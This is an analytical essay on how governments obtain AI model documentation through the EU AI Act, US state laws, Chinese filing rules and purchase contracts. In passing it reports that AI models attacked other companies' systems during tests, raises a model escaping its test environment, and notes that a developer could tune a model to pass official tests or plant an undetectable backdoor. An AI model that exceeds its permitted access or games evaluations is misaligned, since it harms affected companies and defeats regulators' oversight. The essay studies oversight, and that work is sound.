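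Dependence on the manufacturer for maintenance is a weaker parallel for AI, mainly because developers replace models within months. F/A-18 officials spent more than ten years trying to buy data for a cable because the aircraft remained in service. An agency that spent that long seeking one model's training records would probably no longer want the model by the time it got them. It can also switch to another developer's model, whereas the army cannot replace its whole Stryker fleet to avoid an expensive repair contract. The agency's dependence is more likely to come from what it has built around the model, such as instructions, connections to its databases and staff routines.

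This reassurance does not apply to models inside long-lived equipment. If a navy approves a ship's navigation system that contains a particular model, every replacement may require new tests and a new approval. The navy might therefore keep the old model for years after its developer had lost interest in it. It would then need much the same things that F-35 maintainers lack: repair data, permission to use it, and people who can do the work. A contract for such a model should treat it as part of the ship rather than as an office software subscription.

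Because software is easy to copy, an agency that holds a model's weights and has permission to copy them never has to strip one machine to repair another. But an agency that only rents access over the internet is worse off than the F/A-18's mechanics, who can at least take parts from other aircraft.

Copying also removes the simplest form of the Fogbank problem, because a saved model keeps the effects of any useful accident in its training, even one that nobody noticed. The problem returns only if someone has to train the model again. In an invented example, a faulty filter left many duplicate pages of medical guidance in the original data, and the repetition made the model more reliable on dosage questions. A later team with a better filter would remove the duplicates, as the written procedure required, and might produce a worse model. A team that rebuilds a model therefore needs the data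 its predecessors actually used as well as a description of what they meant to use.

Even that may leave less understanding than the Fogbank engineers eventually gained, since they could add the impurity deliberately once they had identified it. AI developers often cannot find an equally clear cause for a model's behaviour, even with the original staff and all the records. A government cannot contract for an explanation that nobody has, but it can require the developer to disclose the failures it has observed and the inputs that caused them. Officials can then check whether a repaired or retrained model fails in the same way.

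## Disclosure required by law or promised by agreement

Governments can obtain documents about models they are not buying by passing a law or by asking the developer. The European Union has the most detailed law, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers that refuse to answer. California, New York and China have narrower rules, while the US federal government relies on voluntary promises from developers.

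### Duties for every general-purpose model in the EU

The AI Act applies to any developer that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company has its headquarters. The text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page gives each developer four duties:

- to write technical documentation and keep it up to date, covering how it trained and tested the model and what the tests found, and to hand this over if the AI Office or a national authority asks;
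- to give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits and to meet their own duties under the Act;
- to adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- to publish a summary of the content it used for training.

The public gets only the summary. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the summary should help people such as copyright holders exercise their rights.

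A developer that releases a model under a free and open-source licence, and publishes its weights, architecture and usage information, does not have to write the documentation for officials or for companies that build on the model. This exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The duties began on 2 August 2025, and models already on the market then have a transitional period, as Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains.

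Annex XI of the Act lists the minimum contents of the documentation for officials. Annex XII lists the minimum contents of the documentation for downstream providers, the companies that build AI systems on someone else's model. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted, covers both annexes in a single *Model Documentation Form*. The table below summarises the form and includes its recommended word counts. "Officials" means both the AI Office and national authorities.

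| Part of the form | What the developer records | Who can receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Developer; model name and versions; release dates; any earlier model it is based on | Officials and downstream providers |
| Authenticity | A hash (digital fingerprint) of the model's files, or the web address of a hosted service | Officials |
| Architecture | General description (20 words) | Officials and downstream providers |
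| Design | Main design choices and the reasons for them (100 words) | Officials |
| Size | Number of weights | AI Office; the others get a range |
| Distribution and licences | Sales channels; licence terms; any code or data released with the model | Officials and downstream providers, in varying detail |
| Use | Acceptable use policy; intended or prohibited uses (200 words); suitable types of system (300 words) | Officials and downstream providers |
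| Integration | Technical means, hardware and software needed to use the model (100 words each) | Downstream providers |
| Training process | Stages, methods and what the training optimises for (400 words); reasons for key choices (200 words) | Officials |
| Data sources | Types of data; broad categories of source, such as web crawling or user data | Officials and downstream providers |
| Data selection | How the developer obtained and chose the data (300 words); subjects, regions and languages (200 words) | Officials |
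| Data processing | Cleaning and other preparation (300 words) | Officials and downstream providers |
| Data problems | Methods for detecting illegal or unsuitable material (400 words) and bias (200 words) | Officials |
| Amount of data | Number of text fragments, images or hours of video | Officials, with more precision for the AI Office |
| Compute and time | Operations used in training; days on each type of chip | AI Office; national authorities get rough figures |
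| Energy | Electricity used in training; compute used for a standard task after training | Officials |

The recommended lengths of the entries on architecture, design, training and data total about 2,100 words. An official could learn from these entries that a developer filtered its data and trained the model on human preferences, but could not check either statement. The form has no field for the filtering code, the training logs, the rules for scoring answers or the test results, although Article 53 includes test results in the documentation.

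The numbers are more useful, because the AI Office can check them against each other. The form's sample figures show how this works, though they do not describe one real model. A model with 73 billion weights trained on 15 trillion fragments of text would need about 6.6 × 10^24 operations, at six operations per weight per fragment. If the developer reported the form's sample figure of 2.4 × 10^25, the office would have reason to ask what the rest of the compute was for. It might have been used for repeated passes over the data or a long post-training run. A national authority could not do this calculation, because it would get only a range for the model's size and the order of magnitude of its compute.

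The authenticity entry could help an evaluator confirm that the model under test is the one on sale. An evaluator can detect any change to a file by checking its hash, but a web address is much weaker evidence because the developer can replace the model without changing the address.

Developers that sign the code promise to have this information ready when they release a model, to update it when the model changes, and to keep old versions until ten years after release. They also promise to answer further questions from downstream providers within 14 days, except in unusual circumstances. The AI Office receives the form only if it asks, and may ask only for the items it strictly needs at the time. National authorities must send their requests through the office.

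### Extra duties for the most capable models

According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Article 55 of the Act also requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against cyberattack and physical intrusion.

For these developers, the European Commission (2025) code has a separate safety chapter. It requires a Model Report with much more detail than the form, including:

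- how the developer built the model, in general terms, and how it differs from the developer's other models;
- how the developer uses the model, including to build or evaluate other models;
- the principles it should follow, the topics it should refuse and its system prompt;
- why the developer considers the risks acceptable, and what would change that judgement;
- the results of all relevant evaluations, with the tasks, the scoring method and the way testers tried to draw out the model's abilities;
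- a comparison of the risks with and without safeguards;
- security measures;
- reports from outside evaluators, or a reason for not using any;
- a general account of how the developer plans to change the model in the next six months.

This covers a large part of what an evaluator needs to interpret a safety test. The developer must also supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. An official can see from five samples what a test looked like, but can learn little about how often the model succeeded. If it succeeded in 2% of attempts, five random samples would include a success only about one time in ten. The AI Office can ask for a larger set, and would need one to check a reported success rate.

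The developer sends the Model Report to the AI Office without being asked, normally by the time the model goes on sale. It may redact only what national security law requires. If the office believes a developer is acting in good faith, the developer can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, but it must meanwhile send an interim version explaining why it considers the risks acceptable. Officials may therefore not see the detailed test results until three weeks after the public can use the model. A developer generally has to update the report at least every six months for its most capable models.

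Signing the code is voluntary, but developers must still meet their duties under the Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page lists 21 organisations that have signed all of it, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list. A developer that does not sign must show its compliance another way, and the Commission decides whether that is adequate. Under Article 53, only companies that follow harmonised European standards receive a formal presumption of compliance, and the code itself states that adherence is not conclusive evidence. CSET therefore goes too far when it writes that regulators will assume that signatories comply.

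### From a request for documents to a fine

A case against a developer can go through these steps:

1. **Dialogue.** The AI Office may first discuss the matter with the developer, but does not have to.
2. **Request for information.** The Commission can demand the documentation and anything else it needs to assess whether the developer complies. The European Commission's *Article 91* page says the request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the fines for wrong or incomplete answers. The developer is responsible for the answer even if its lawyers wrote it.
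3. **Evaluation.** If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself after consulting the AI Board, on which the member states sit. Under the rules on the European Commission's *Article 92* page, it can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk, for example after a warning from the Act's scientific panel.
4. **Access.** The Commission specifies the access it wants and can appoint independent experts to do the tests.
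5. **Corrective measures.** The Commission can require the developer to reduce a risk, and in serious cases can restrict the model or remove it from the EU market.
6. **Fine.** The Commission sends its preliminary findings and gives the developer at least 21 days to reply. The fine can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it.

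A developer with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of up to €300 million for ignoring a request. The same maximum applies to giving a misleading answer, refusing access or breaching the duties themselves, so a developer has little to gain by withholding evidence of a breach. The Commission normally has five years to impose a fine, but each new request for documents restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years.

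The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission ask for access to a model's source code, weights and hosting infrastructure, including every level of access that the developer's own staff have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what officials are doing, because the developer could otherwise learn the tests and adjust the model to pass them. As written, these powers provide most of the white-box access that Casper and colleagues wanted for auditors.

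In an emergency, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings if it finds an apparent breach and a risk of serious damage. These measures may include keeping a model off the market.

### Access to Mythos before the powers took effect

The Commission could not enforce its rules until August 2026. That spring, it wanted to learn about Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that had set off a debate about AI and cybersecurity. Anthropic had given the model only to selected technology partners and security companies. By May the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic and still had no access to the model, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The UK's AI Security Institute had already tested it directly.

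The public account does not establish that Anthropic refused. When a journalist asked whether the Commission had requested access, its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, avoided the question. OpenAI had offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber. The Commission had not decided which of its bodies would use that access, and Regnier gave no details of how they would keep it secure.

Anthropic later offered Mythos to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that once the powers took effect in August, companies would have to answer requests for information and give access where necessary.

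The Decoder presents the episode as proof that EU regulators depended on companies' goodwill. That was true in the spring, but the UK institute also depended on goodwill and did better. It had a large technical staff and an established working relationship with developers, so a company had reason to expect useful findings in return for access. The Commission can now compel a developer to give it access to a model, but it still needs enough skilled testers and a secure place for them to work.

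### The first requests for information

The Commission soon had a reason to use its powers when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in late July 2026 that their models had attacked other companies' systems during tests. Both had told the Commission before the incidents became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

The Commission sent its first formal requests in late August. Borak (2026), a reporter for the regulatory news service MLex, wrote on 26 August that the Commission had already contacted companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, which must be too late for at least some of them.

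The requests came in two sets. One went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered safety, security, outside evaluations and how companies monitor their models after release. The other covered compliance with copyright law and included a demand for detailed summaries of training data. It went to companies that had neither published a summary nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

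Sources disagree about how many companies received each set of requests. Mondaq reports that more than 30 received the copyright requests. Borak, quoting a Commission spokesman, and a report on the Swiss financial site cash.ch both give more than 30 as the total for the two sets. The spokesman's figure is probably more reliable, and it would mean that fewer companies had failed to publish a summary than Mondaq reports.

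In September the Commission said it was building its own secure test environments to avoid relying on developers' statements, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). In October Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients of the Commission's requests. She had also called a meeting of the scientific panel, 60 experts who advise on enforcement. Arab 48 reported on 11 October that the Commission was reviewing the replies, and noted that a request does not establish that a company has broken the law.

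The requests also raised the legal question of whether the Act covers unreleased models, which affects how much officials can learn about them. Some lawyers argue that the Act covers only models on the market, and the summer's incidents happened during tests. A Commission official replied that the Commission would not apply the rules to testing, but that the Act would apply if a model escaped its test environment and affected the EU market. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, this interpretation could lead to the first legal disputes between the Commission and the companies.

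The official's answer would still leave a gap. A developer might use a powerful model internally for months without releasing it or having an accident that affects Europe. The code would require its Model Report only when it put the model on the market. METR, by contrast, has examined internal models at four companies because the companies agreed to it.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

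SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report on its intended uses, the restrictions on its use, the results of their risk assessments and the role of any outside evaluators. Smaller frontier developers must publish a shorter report. The law does not require any of these developers to describe a model's architecture, training data or compute.

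California's government receives some information that the public does not. Large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. These summaries give California regular information about unreleased models, while the EU's rules do not clearly provide for this. Frontier developers must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

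The state's attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to publish or report. For a developer with revenue of $10 billion, that is 0.01% of revenue. The law therefore deters developers more through the embarrassment of a public case than through the fine.

New York's RAISE Act follows California's approach. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments with the legislature, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish their safety frameworks and report any safety incident to the state within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

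The Act also creates an office in New York's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers and publish annual reports on them. The department already supervises banks and insurers, so it has experience reading confidential company records, but it will need different specialists to judge whether a developer's safety tests support its conclusions.

### China's filing rules

China requires providers to submit some documents before a service opens to the public. Under the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, a provider must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The requirement covers most public chatbots. The rules do not apply to models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in China.

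A provider submits its file to the local branch of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator. The file includes a security assessment, the rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. A technical standard from 2024 specifies the tests. For example, reviewers check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data by hand, and at least 96% must be acceptable. The provider also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those asked in the test.

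During an inspection, officials can require the provider to explain the source, size and type of its training data and how its algorithm works. A provider that does not comply may have to suspend its service. Companies have a strong incentive to file, since they cannot sell their product without approval.

The Chinese rules give officials more detail about data and filters than SB 53 does, but they were written largely to control what a model says, including on political subjects. A model could refuse every banned political question and still help someone attack a computer network, so a successful filing is weak evidence about the dangers that the EU's Model Report covers.

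### The American federal route

The US federal government also briefly required disclosure. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to require reports from companies developing models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Companies had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, who held the model weights, how the companies protected those weights, and the results of safety tests. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule to collect this information every quarter, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order.

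Most disclosure now happens under voluntary agreements. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. They gave it access to major new models before and after release, so that it could test them and suggest improvements. An executive order on early access to models followed in June 2026. A developer that withdraws from a voluntary agreement faces no fine, but it may lose goodwill with the US government.

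In September 2026 companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a further set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

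The auditors will therefore start work, or at least sign their contracts, a month before those standards are due. An early contract could leave out records that later matter under the standards. The documents also go to an auditor whom the company pays. Unless the standards require the auditor to share its findings, the government may learn only that an audit took place.

### What each route delivers

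The table compares the design information each route gives officials or downstream providers, and how much that information would help an agency maintain a model.

| Route | Design information | Use for maintenance |
|---|---|---|
| EU documentation form | Short descriptions of architecture, data and training; model size and compute | Some: lists the hardware and software needed to use the model, but only for downstream providers |
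| EU Model Report | Test methods and results; safeguards; system prompt; general account of training | Some: test scores and the system prompt would help with monitoring |
| EU evaluation powers | Potentially source code and weights | None: access is for the evaluation |
| SB 53 | Intended uses and risk summaries | Almost none |
| RAISE Act | Safety framework and incident reports | Almost none |
| Chinese filing | Data labelling rules; blocked keywords; test questions; further details on inspection | Some: keywords and test questions would help to repair filters |
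| 2023 US order (revoked) | Training plans; who held the weights; security; safety test results | Almost none |
| CAISSI agreements | Whatever the developer agrees to share | None guaranteed |
| White House accord | Whatever the auditors pass on | None guaranteed |

Even in the entries marked "some", the documents go to regulators rather than to the agencies that use the models. The Model Report goes to the AI Office, which must protect its confidential contents, so the health ministry that runs the model would not normally see it. Chinese providers file their test questions with an internet regulator.

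A European agency would do better to rely on its status as a downstream provider. If it builds a system on a general-purpose model and puts it into service under its own name, the Act entitles it to information from the model's developer. It could ask a signatory of the code for further details it needs to integrate the model, and it could complain to the AI Office if the developer did not provide the information the Act requires. This information would help staff install a model correctly on the agency's own servers and identify the software it depends on, but a developer that hosts the model itself can write "N/A" under hardware and software.

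None of these routes gives an agency its own copy of a model's weights, training data or training code. The Commission might inspect all three during an evaluation, but it could not pass them to a ministry whose supplier had gone bankrupt. An agency that wants to repair or retrain a model has to obtain these materials and the right to use them from the developer when it buys the model.

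## Disclosure required by purchase contracts

A government can make documents a condition of a sale without passing a law. A developer that refuses loses the sale, whereas a regulator without legal powers can only repeat its request. Contracts therefore matter most in the United States, where federal officials otherwise rely on voluntary promises. But a contract binds only the company that signs it, often an integrator that builds a product on another developer's model. A developer with plenty of other customers can also decline the sale.

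### What the White House tells agencies to obtain

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, has issued two memoranda that govern how agencies buy AI. M-25-22, from April 2025, is mainly about dependence on suppliers. It tells agencies to seek terms that allow them to move their data and models elsewhere, transfer the vendor's knowledge to agency staff, and make licences and prices clear. Contracts must also specify who owns what and bar vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without the agency's consent. Holland & Knight's *Trump Administration Issues AI Memoranda And Executive Order With Government Contracts Impacts* advises contractors to expect terms on transparency, portability and access to data. M-25-22 does not cover national security systems.

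M-26-04, from December 2025, carries out an executive order against buying models with what the White House considers ideological bias. An agency that buys a large language model (LLM) has to obtain at least:

- the acceptable use policy, which sets out what customers may and may not do with the model;
- a model card, system card or data card;
- guidance for the people who will use the model;
- a way for those people to report bad outputs.

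An agency that wants more information can ask about training steps that affect accuracy, the results of bias tests, the controls customers can set, and any changes that companies between the developer and the agency have made. The executive order told officials to avoid demanding model weights or other sensitive technical data where practicable.

Large developers already publish use policies and system cards for most of their models, so the minimum list adds little to what officials can download. The longer list is closer to what an evaluator needs, but its purpose is to detect political bias. A developer could answer every question on it without telling the agency whether an outsider could trick the model into revealing benefit records.

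### Three versions of one contract clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that agencies across the government can buy from, so its standard terms reach many sellers. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), published in March, was the first draft of its AI clause, number 552.239-7001. It would have required contractors to supply documents on request, including system cards, methods of testing for bias, known limitations, performance figures and an account of how the system makes decisions. Agencies could also have asked for anything else they needed to monitor the system or assess its impact.

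The duty to provide the listed documents covered only "existing commercial documentation or disclosures", so a developer that had never written a risk assessment would not have had to write one. The government had to keep confidential documents to itself unless the law required disclosure. The draft defined "Government" as any body entitled to buy through GSA, so agencies could probably have shared these documents with each other.

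The draft also let the government run its own benchmarks at any time on the version of the model its staff used. The benchmarks counted as government data, so the draft barred contractors from training models on them. Although this gave the government only black-box access, it would have been enough to detect many unannounced updates.

The licence allowed an agency to use the system for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred the system from refusing requests because of the vendor's own policies. But the same paragraph ruled out any duty to retrain the model or alter its weights, so a contractor could have switched off its filters and still delivered a model that refused requests because of its post-training.

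GSA published a second draft in June and took comments until 3 August. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) reports that the new draft dropped both the broad licence and the ban on refusals. The draft also exempted proprietary source code, model weights and trade secrets from disclosure. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) interprets this exemption as a direct response to industry's concerns.

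GSA issued the final clause on 28 September, and it took effect on 19 October. The clause is a class deviation, which changes an agency's purchasing rules before any formal rulemaking. A deviation lasts until GSA withdraws it or writes it into the regulations (Koses, 2026, *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*).

| Subject | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
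|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Existing documents on request; within 30 days of award, a list of AI systems and any changes made to satisfy non-federal rules | Documentation duty remains, without source code, weights or trade secrets | Disclosure of changes made for a foreign government; published summaries do not mention the June exemption |
| Licence | Any lawful government purpose | The purposes and scope of the contract | Licence to use the model; contractor keeps the model and its earlier work |
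| Notice of changes and incidents | Reasonable efforts to offer 30 days' trial of a major new version; 7 days to report weaker safeguards; 72 hours for incidents | 72 hours for incidents, even at a supplier and with no effect on government data | 30 days before replacing a model; 5 business days after a provider announces a withdrawal; 7 days to report weaker safeguards or performance; 72 hours for incidents that may affect government data |
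| Traceability | Summary of intermediate steps, with the choice of model, the reasons for it, and sources | Disclosure of intermediate steps | Summary of the steps the system records |
| Exit | Data export in open formats; deletion at the end; contractor pays reasonable decommissioning costs if it loses the contract over bias | Those costs capped, and due only after written notice and a failure to fix the problem | Data export in open formats; deletion, including fine-tuned weights; decommissioning costs capped at 25% of the order |

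It is unclear whether the June exemption survived. Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026), FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* and a MeriTalk report all describe the final clause without mentioning the exemption. Mondaq (2026) reports a new provision under which the government gains no ownership of a contractor's existing models, scripts, technical methods or know-how. However, a company can own a document and still have to show it to a customer, so a contractor should check the documentation paragraph itself before relying on the exemption.

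If the final clause still covers only existing commercial documents, the answer may make little practical difference for weights and source code, which developers do not normally give to customers. The exemption would matter more for trade secrets, a category broad enough to include a description of how a developer trained its model.

### What the final clause gives an agency

The final clause applies only when the government is buying a system in which an LLM is a "material feature" and government data goes directly into the model or comes out of it. A company that uses a chatbot internally to draft invoices generally does not have to disclose anything.

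For a model an agency buys, the notice periods are probably the most useful part. If a provider announces it will withdraw a model in 60 days, the contractor must tell the agency within five business days, which leaves about 53 days to test a replacement. The contractor must also use its best efforts to provide access to the successor.

An agency may start using a worse model before it learns of the change. The contractor has seven days to report a change that materially increases bias, weakens safeguards or degrades performance. In the March draft, the seven days ran from when the contractor identified the change, which could be long after it happened. An integrator may never identify the change if its supplier does not mention it. Agencies therefore still need their own saved test answers to detect such changes.

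MeriTalk reports that the traceability rule requires the system to provide a summary of the steps it records, through its user interface and an audit trail, but not to explain the model's internal reasoning. If a model opened three files and searched the web before rejecting a benefit claim, an official could see those steps and check whether it opened the right files, but could not learn why it gave one file more weight than another. This limit seems sensible, since no developer can reliably explain a model's internal reasoning.

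The terms serve an agency that has paid for fine-tuning least well when the contract ends. The government owns "custom developments" made specifically for it, but the contractor must delete them at the end of the contract, including any fine-tuned weights, unless the contracting officer directs otherwise in writing. Deletion protects confidential data but also destroys work the agency paid for. Even if the officer asks for the weights, the agency may not be able to use them, because a fully fine-tuned model contains the developer's base model, which still belongs to the developer. The agency is more certain to keep its own data. If that data includes the fine-tuning examples, the agency could use them to fine-tune another company's model.

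### What industry's objections changed

Contractors objected to both drafts, and GSA accepted many of their points. The March draft would have banned AI components made or controlled by non-US companies. The June draft replaced the ban with a duty to "maximize" the use of American models.

In another complaint, the law firm Baker Botts wrote that the March draft required broad disclosure of potential trade secrets, including how developers trained their models, within 30 days of a contract award. That overstates the 30-day rule, which covered only the identity of the AI systems and whether anyone had modified them to meet outside rules, though the draft's separate, open-ended request for documents could still have covered training methods. Baker Botts also warned that the terms might drive away the leading providers and leave the government with less capable ones. The June exemption addressed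 the complaint about trade secrets.

Disclosure requirements were harder to apply to integrators, who cannot hand over what their suppliers will not give them. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) objected that integrators could not compel developers to disclose a model's intermediate steps. The final clause calls for "commercially reasonable means" of tracing what a system did, and only for steps that the system records.

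The June draft also imposed duties on companies according to their role, such as developer or operator. PSC (2026), a statement by the Professional Services Council, which represents government contractors, called the resulting obligations unworkable for developers of open-weight models, who may have no contract with anyone in the chain. Bruce Andrews of Nvidia argued that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship", and GSA largely adopted this approach. Subcontractors now take on duties only if they handle government data.

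*Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia had major objections to the "unbiased AI principles" and to the possible exclusion of open-source AI. GSA replaced the principles with a duty to make reasonable efforts towards accuracy and objectivity. It also exempted models from having the foreign-control rules passed down to them if their developers publish the architecture, weights, code and data. Publishing only the weights is not enough.

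The March draft counted logs and metadata among the outputs that the government owned and could export. Participants at GSA's listening session in July objected to this treatment of logs, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Mondaq reports that the final definition of outputs excludes logs and metadata, which may deprive agencies of useful evidence. The audit trail may fill part of the gap, but an agency that wants complete logs after a contract ends should ask for them separately.

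GSA kept the provision that the clause overrides a vendor's commercial terms, which gives civilian agencies a stronger starting position than the Pentagon has when it buys commercial software under the developer's usual licence. PSC had also asked for a phased introduction, but the effective date was only three weeks after the final text. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) found that some commenters were relieved by the result but still worried about how the clause would work in practice.

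### Defence purchasing and the dispute with Anthropic

The Defense Department has put more weight on speed and freedom of use. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (the administration's name for the department). It calls for the department to be able to deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release. It gave officials 180 days to add "any lawful use" language to contracts for AI services. To avoid dependence on one supplier, the department is to use modular systems with open interfaces, which let it replace one component without rebuilding the rest.

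Replacing models quickly reduces the need for maintenance documents, because the department does not have to repair a model it is about to discard, but it increases the need for test records. The EU's code suggests 20 business days for most outside evaluations, which would take up almost all of the 30 days. To keep to its schedule, a department will have to rely heavily on the developer's own results or start testing before release.

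The department's dispute with Anthropic began over how it could use Claude, the company's model, not over documents. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* describes a reported ultimatum that the company allow use for "all lawful purposes". The administration ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

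In court, the government argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models after selling them was a security risk, because a supplier that objects to a mission might change the model's behaviour or switch it off at a critical moment. Anthropic's head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, replied in a court filing that the company could not disable or alter a model the military was already running, and that updates needed approval from the government and its cloud provider. Anthropic also argued that the government was punishing it for its views.

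Courts have disagreed about the designations. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one, with the majority accepting the government's security argument. The designations rest on different laws, so the first ruling does not cancel the second. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

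Whatever the courts decide about motive, a contract could help settle the factual part of the security question. If a model runs on government computers, officials can record a hash of its files, require their own approval for every update, and log who had access. They cannot do this for a model that runs on the developer's own cloud, whoever the supplier is.

Hashes and logs cannot show whether a developer trained an unwanted behaviour into the model before delivery. Officials would need the training records and access to the model's internals to check for this, and even these might not reveal a well-hidden backdoor. Documents also cannot resolve the original disagreement, because the Pentagon could know exactly how Anthropic trained Claude and still want to use it in ways the company opposes.

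### Buyers who do not know what to ask for

A right to request documents is of little use if officials do not know which ones to request. GAO has repeatedly found that agencies lack this knowledge. In *DOD Needs Department-Wide Guidance to Inform Acquisitions* (2023), it reported that the Defense Department was already buying a good deal of AI without department-wide guidance on how to do so. Each office had to decide for itself which data rights to seek and how to test what it received.

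GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined purchases by the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security, the Department of Veterans Affairs and GSA. Officials said they had difficulty getting technical experts to help them define what they needed and judge what vendors offered. GAO recommended that all four agencies collect lessons from their purchases and apply them to later ones. Without such a record, an office may sign a contract that doesn't require notice of model updates, even though another office has already learned that it should.

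A contracting officer with no technical training can insert a standard clause and automatically get the notice periods and testing rights it contains. But the clause does not help the officer determine which version of a model a system card describes, or whether a test result came from one attempt or many.

Agencies have knowledge of their own work that developers lack. A benefits office can take several hundred claims that experienced staff have already decided, remove the names, and use them as a private test before it buys a model and after every update. The office already employs people who understand benefit law, which is the expertise needed to write the test.

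## Trade secrets and confidential disclosure

Trade secrecy rarely stops a government from reading a record that a law or contract entitles it to read, though developers may raise it as an objection. It mostly limits what officials may do with the record afterwards, and it may let the developer claim compensation if they publish it.

### Which records count as trade secrets

Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information is a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. It must also have economic value because others who could profit from it do not know it and could not readily discover it by proper means. Proper means include buying a product and taking it apart, but not bribing an employee. State laws and the EU's Trade Secrets Directive use much the same test. No office registers trade secrets in advance, so a "confidential" stamp shows only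 that the owner believes the information qualifies.

Unpublished weights qualify most easily as trade secrets. A rival that obtained them would have a finished model without paying to train it, and developers let few people copy them. Customers can train an imitation on the model's answers, but the imitation will have different weights. A developer that offers its weights for download, as Qwen does with Qwen3.8, gives up trade secret protection for them.

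The details of a training recipe usually qualify as trade secrets too, but its outline does not, because any competent engineer knows that developers filter their data and train on human preferences. The exact filtering rules, or the settings that kept a long run stable, may be known only inside one company. Failed experiments can also qualify, because knowing about them would save a rival from repeating them. David Robusto of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation warned in Tech Brew's *Report points to gaps in what tech companies share about AI models* that rivals might reverse-engineer a developer's work from details in its documentation. But training secrets can lose their value quickly, and a method that every laboratory uses is no longer secret. Several groups matched DeepSeek's R1 within months.

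A developer's use of public web pages as training data would not be a trade secret, because the pages are public and website owners can often see which companies' software has copied them. But a selection of public material can be a trade secret if rivals do not know what the developer chose and would gain from knowing. The proportions of code, books and conversation in the training data might therefore qualify.

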